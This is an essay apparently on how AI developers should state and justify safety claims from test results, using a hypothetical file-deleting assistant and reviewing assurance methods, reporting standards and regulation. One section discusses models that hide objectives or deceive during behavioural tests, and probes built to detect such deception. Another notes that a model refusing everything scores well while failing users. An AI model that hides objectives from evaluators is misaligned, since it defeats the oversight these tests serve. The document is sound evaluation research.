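Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed techniques. For each, they tried to refute the claim that it gives a suitable basis for deciding whether to put a system into service. Most of the proposers had worked through one example and shown that the result looked plausible, and only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway argue that whoever proposes a technique bears the burden of proof, and that one plausible example cannot meet it. They reproduced the published example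 where they could, then looked for a similar case in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine of the twelve.

An average can hide the failure of something the whole argument depends on. Suppose the file assistant's safety case depends on five things, including the checking program, and engineers give each a confidence of 0.95. If they then learn that the checker does not work, its value drops to zero and the 3,000 clean trials become worthless. But an equally weighted average of the five is still 0.76, which makes the argument look fairly strong.

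Multiplying the probabilities avoids this mistake but requires the claims to be independent. If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true, each with a probability of 0.95, its probability is 0.36. Without independence, it could be anywhere between 0 and 0.95. Supporters of numerical confidence have more recently proposed calculating with ranges like this, and report that their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The ranges don't overstate what is known, but for a long argument they may be too wide to help anyone decide.

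Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample isn't enough to reject a technique, because one that sometimes fails may still be better on average than the alternatives. To show that a technique is better, its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies. Until somebody does them, a figure such as "93 per cent confidence that the system is safe" deserves much less trust than the confidence limits that testers calculate from random trials, because those limits come from a procedure with a known error rate.

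Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, also judge confidence by more than a single number. They first ask whether the argument is logically sound, meaning that its conclusion follows if the lower claims are true. They allow probabilities for the evidence and the claims built on it. They also want a record of the doubts the team investigated and the risks that remain.

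*Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses probability most convincingly for single pieces of evidence. It recommends confirmation measures, which compare how well the evidence supports a claim with how well it supports the opposite claim. One such measure, the likelihood ratio, doesn't depend on how the engineers structured the rest of the argument. In practice, Assurance 2.0 uses both confirmation and refutation. It requires, as a Bayesian would, evidence that distinguishes a claim from its rivals, and it also requires people to keep looking for ways the claim could be wrong.

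### What developers report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, proposes a standard for what AI developers should publish about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It was written after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and elsewhere. The standard requires developers to give confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty, and to say what evidence could have "falsified" their conclusion. For full credit on the last point, they must also say whether they committed to this interpretation before the tests, either publicly or to a credible third party.

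McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a company tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that red teams get past its safeguards in at least 40 per cent of attempts. If the model later meets three of the conditions, the company can't easily explain the results away.

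The requirement addresses a complaint that critics have already made. In 2025, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* discussed OpenAI's conclusion that its o3 model did not give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats. The model had equalled or beaten human experts on three of the four tests that OpenAI reported, and OpenAI had not said which results would have changed its conclusion. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* with Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk, but he wanted to know how high the scores would have had to be to cross it.

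STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could satisfy the criterion by naming a result that no model is likely to produce, or by promising to change its mind after failures that its test would almost certainly miss. Readers could at least see that it had done so. For the file assistant, the company might write, "we would have stopped the release after one unauthorised deletion in 3,000 tasks". That condition would almost certainly stop the release of an assistant that fails once in 100 tasks, but it has only a 3 per cent chance of stopping one that fails once in 100,000.

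*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules that connect test results to decisions. Each claim is classed as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. Before the test, the company must set the maximum tolerable failure rate, and a claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit for the failure rate does not exceed that maximum. One of the eight rules, "Unresolved is not safe", forbids full release while a claim linked to a serious or irreversible harm is unresolved.

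Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an imaginary customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The company claims that a separate check on its server blocks refunds above a set limit, whatever the agent tries to do, and it tolerates a failure rate of at most 0.10. Testers force 25 attempts and the check blocks them all, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.137, above the tolerated 0.10, so the claim stays unresolved. The company then adds an independent authorisation service, and a separate team forces 60 attempts with no failures. The upper bound falls to 0.060, which supports the claim, but only for this version and under these conditions.

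Even then, the company cannot release the agent fully, because it has also claimed that no unauthorised refund will ever go through, and it has no evidence from realistic use. The rules do allow a 30-day pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests, because tested controls outside the model block the harmful actions.

The example also contains a small inconsistency that could matter to a company near the limit. Srivastava writes that 29 clean trials are enough to support a limit of 0.10, which is correct for a one-sided 95 per cent bound. But the figures of 0.137 and 0.060 are the upper ends of two-sided intervals, which would require 36 clean trials. (The one-sided bound after 25 trials is 0.113, so the claim is unresolved either way.) For the file assistant, the result depends on which calculation the company uses. After 3,000 clean trials, the one-sided bound is just under one in 1,000, which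 supports the claim, but the upper end of the two-sided interval is one in 814, which leaves it unresolved. The company should decide which calculation to use when it chooses the limit.

All the numbers in R-BED's example are invented, and nobody has yet tested whether its rules lead to better decisions. Srivastava says a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The rules also ignore prior odds, so an unfamiliar model needs as many clean trials as the tenth version of a well-understood program. That may be too strict for the well-understood program, but it prevents a company from lowering the standard by choosing an optimistic prior.

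Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic wants developers to publish statistical uncertainty, describe the test set-up so that others can repeat it, and check automated graders against human experts.

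According to Business Standard, Anthropic also warns against relying on how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on that measure but fail people who need help. Similarly, a file assistant that refuses every clean-up request would make no unauthorised deletions. The company should therefore also report how many authorised deletions the assistant carried out.

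Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations and counting a conversation as a failure if any of the model's replies is bad. If a model independently gives a bad reply once in 1,000 messages, about one in 50 conversations of 20 messages will contain a bad reply, so a company that reports a failure rate has to say whether it is per message or per conversation. Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether some change caused the behaviour. If a retrained assistant completes 3,000 trials without failing, that does not show that the retraining helped unless the old version did worse on similar tasks.

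### What the rules ask for

Governments increasingly require tests, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most of the rules it examined do not define a passing result. It found only four mentions of tests for whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in a single framework from New South Wales. A company that must "test for unauthorised actions" could comply by running 30 trials or 30,000, and by presuming the system either safe or unsafe until shown otherwise.

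*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a different problem, based on a review of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. Outside evaluators usually have less access to a system than they would need to check the claims these frameworks require, a difference the paper calls the audit gap. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or put limits on its bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objectives or that it does not deceive people, because a model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same record as one that has none.

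Seth and Sankarapu give their worst rating to California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that requires developers to assess catastrophic risks. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside parties to judge whether models were safe. They write that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk without the means of checking them. They rate Singapore's AI Verify highest because many of its requirements break down into specific properties that testers can measure.

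These ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Laws seldom explicitly require proof that hidden objectives are absent, so Seth and Sankarapu had to infer what evidence each law presupposes, and they checked only four of the 21 texts against the original legal wording. Companies can also often comply by publishing documents. Seth and Sankarapu's logical point doesn't depend on the ratings, though, and it agrees with Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

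One objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices manage with tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what can happen to them. Littlewood and Strigini showed that even in aviation, testing could not establish the failure rates regulators wanted from flight software.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to use evidence from inside the model as well. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on a model's internal signals. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, when a probe doesn't flag a reply, the odds that the reply is deceptive fall by a factor of about 20 or more. But nobody knows whether the probes would catch kinds of deception that the experiment didn't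 include, so the rates may not hold for a new model. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial that combines probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. If outside evaluators cannot reproduce the results, Seth and Sankarapu say, governments should require companies to substantiate narrower claims.

They also state what would change their minds, much as STREAM asks developers to do. For example, they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

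### One clean result, worded four ways

Suppose the company drew its 3,000 tasks at random from requests customers sent in May, ran each once on version 2 of the assistant, and recorded no unauthorised deletions. It could describe this result in at least four ways.

The claim "Our assistant does not delete files without authorisation" is universal, so 3,000 clean trials cannot prove it. The company may hold it as a conjecture and keep trying to refute it, but customers will read it as a promise.

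**"We are 95 per cent certain that it deletes files without authorisation in fewer than one task in 1,000."** The number is about right, but the company has turned a confidence level into a probability that the claim is true. That requires a prior, which the company should publish and justify. The company also leaves out which tasks and which version of the system the result applies to.

The statement "Extensive testing found no evidence of unauthorised deletions" may be true, but the company could have written the same sentence after 30 trials, or with a checking program that never detects a deletion. The company is presuming that the assistant is safe and leaving readers to prove otherwise without the information they would need. The word "extensive" describes the effort put into testing, not the chance of finding a fault.

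**"In 3,000 tasks drawn at random from customers' requests in May, version 2 made no unauthorised deletion. If the tasks were independent, this rules out a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more on such requests, at 95 per cent confidence (one-sided). Our checking program noticed all 50 deletions that we planted to test it. We had told the regulator in advance that a single unauthorised deletion would stop the release. The result does not cover requests written to trick the assistant, later versions, or any difference between its behaviour in tests and in use."**

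The evidence supports this wording, and although it is much longer than the others, readers can act on it. A customer who gives the assistant 200 ordinary tasks a day can work out that the test does not rule out about one lost file every five days, and decide whether to turn on backups first.
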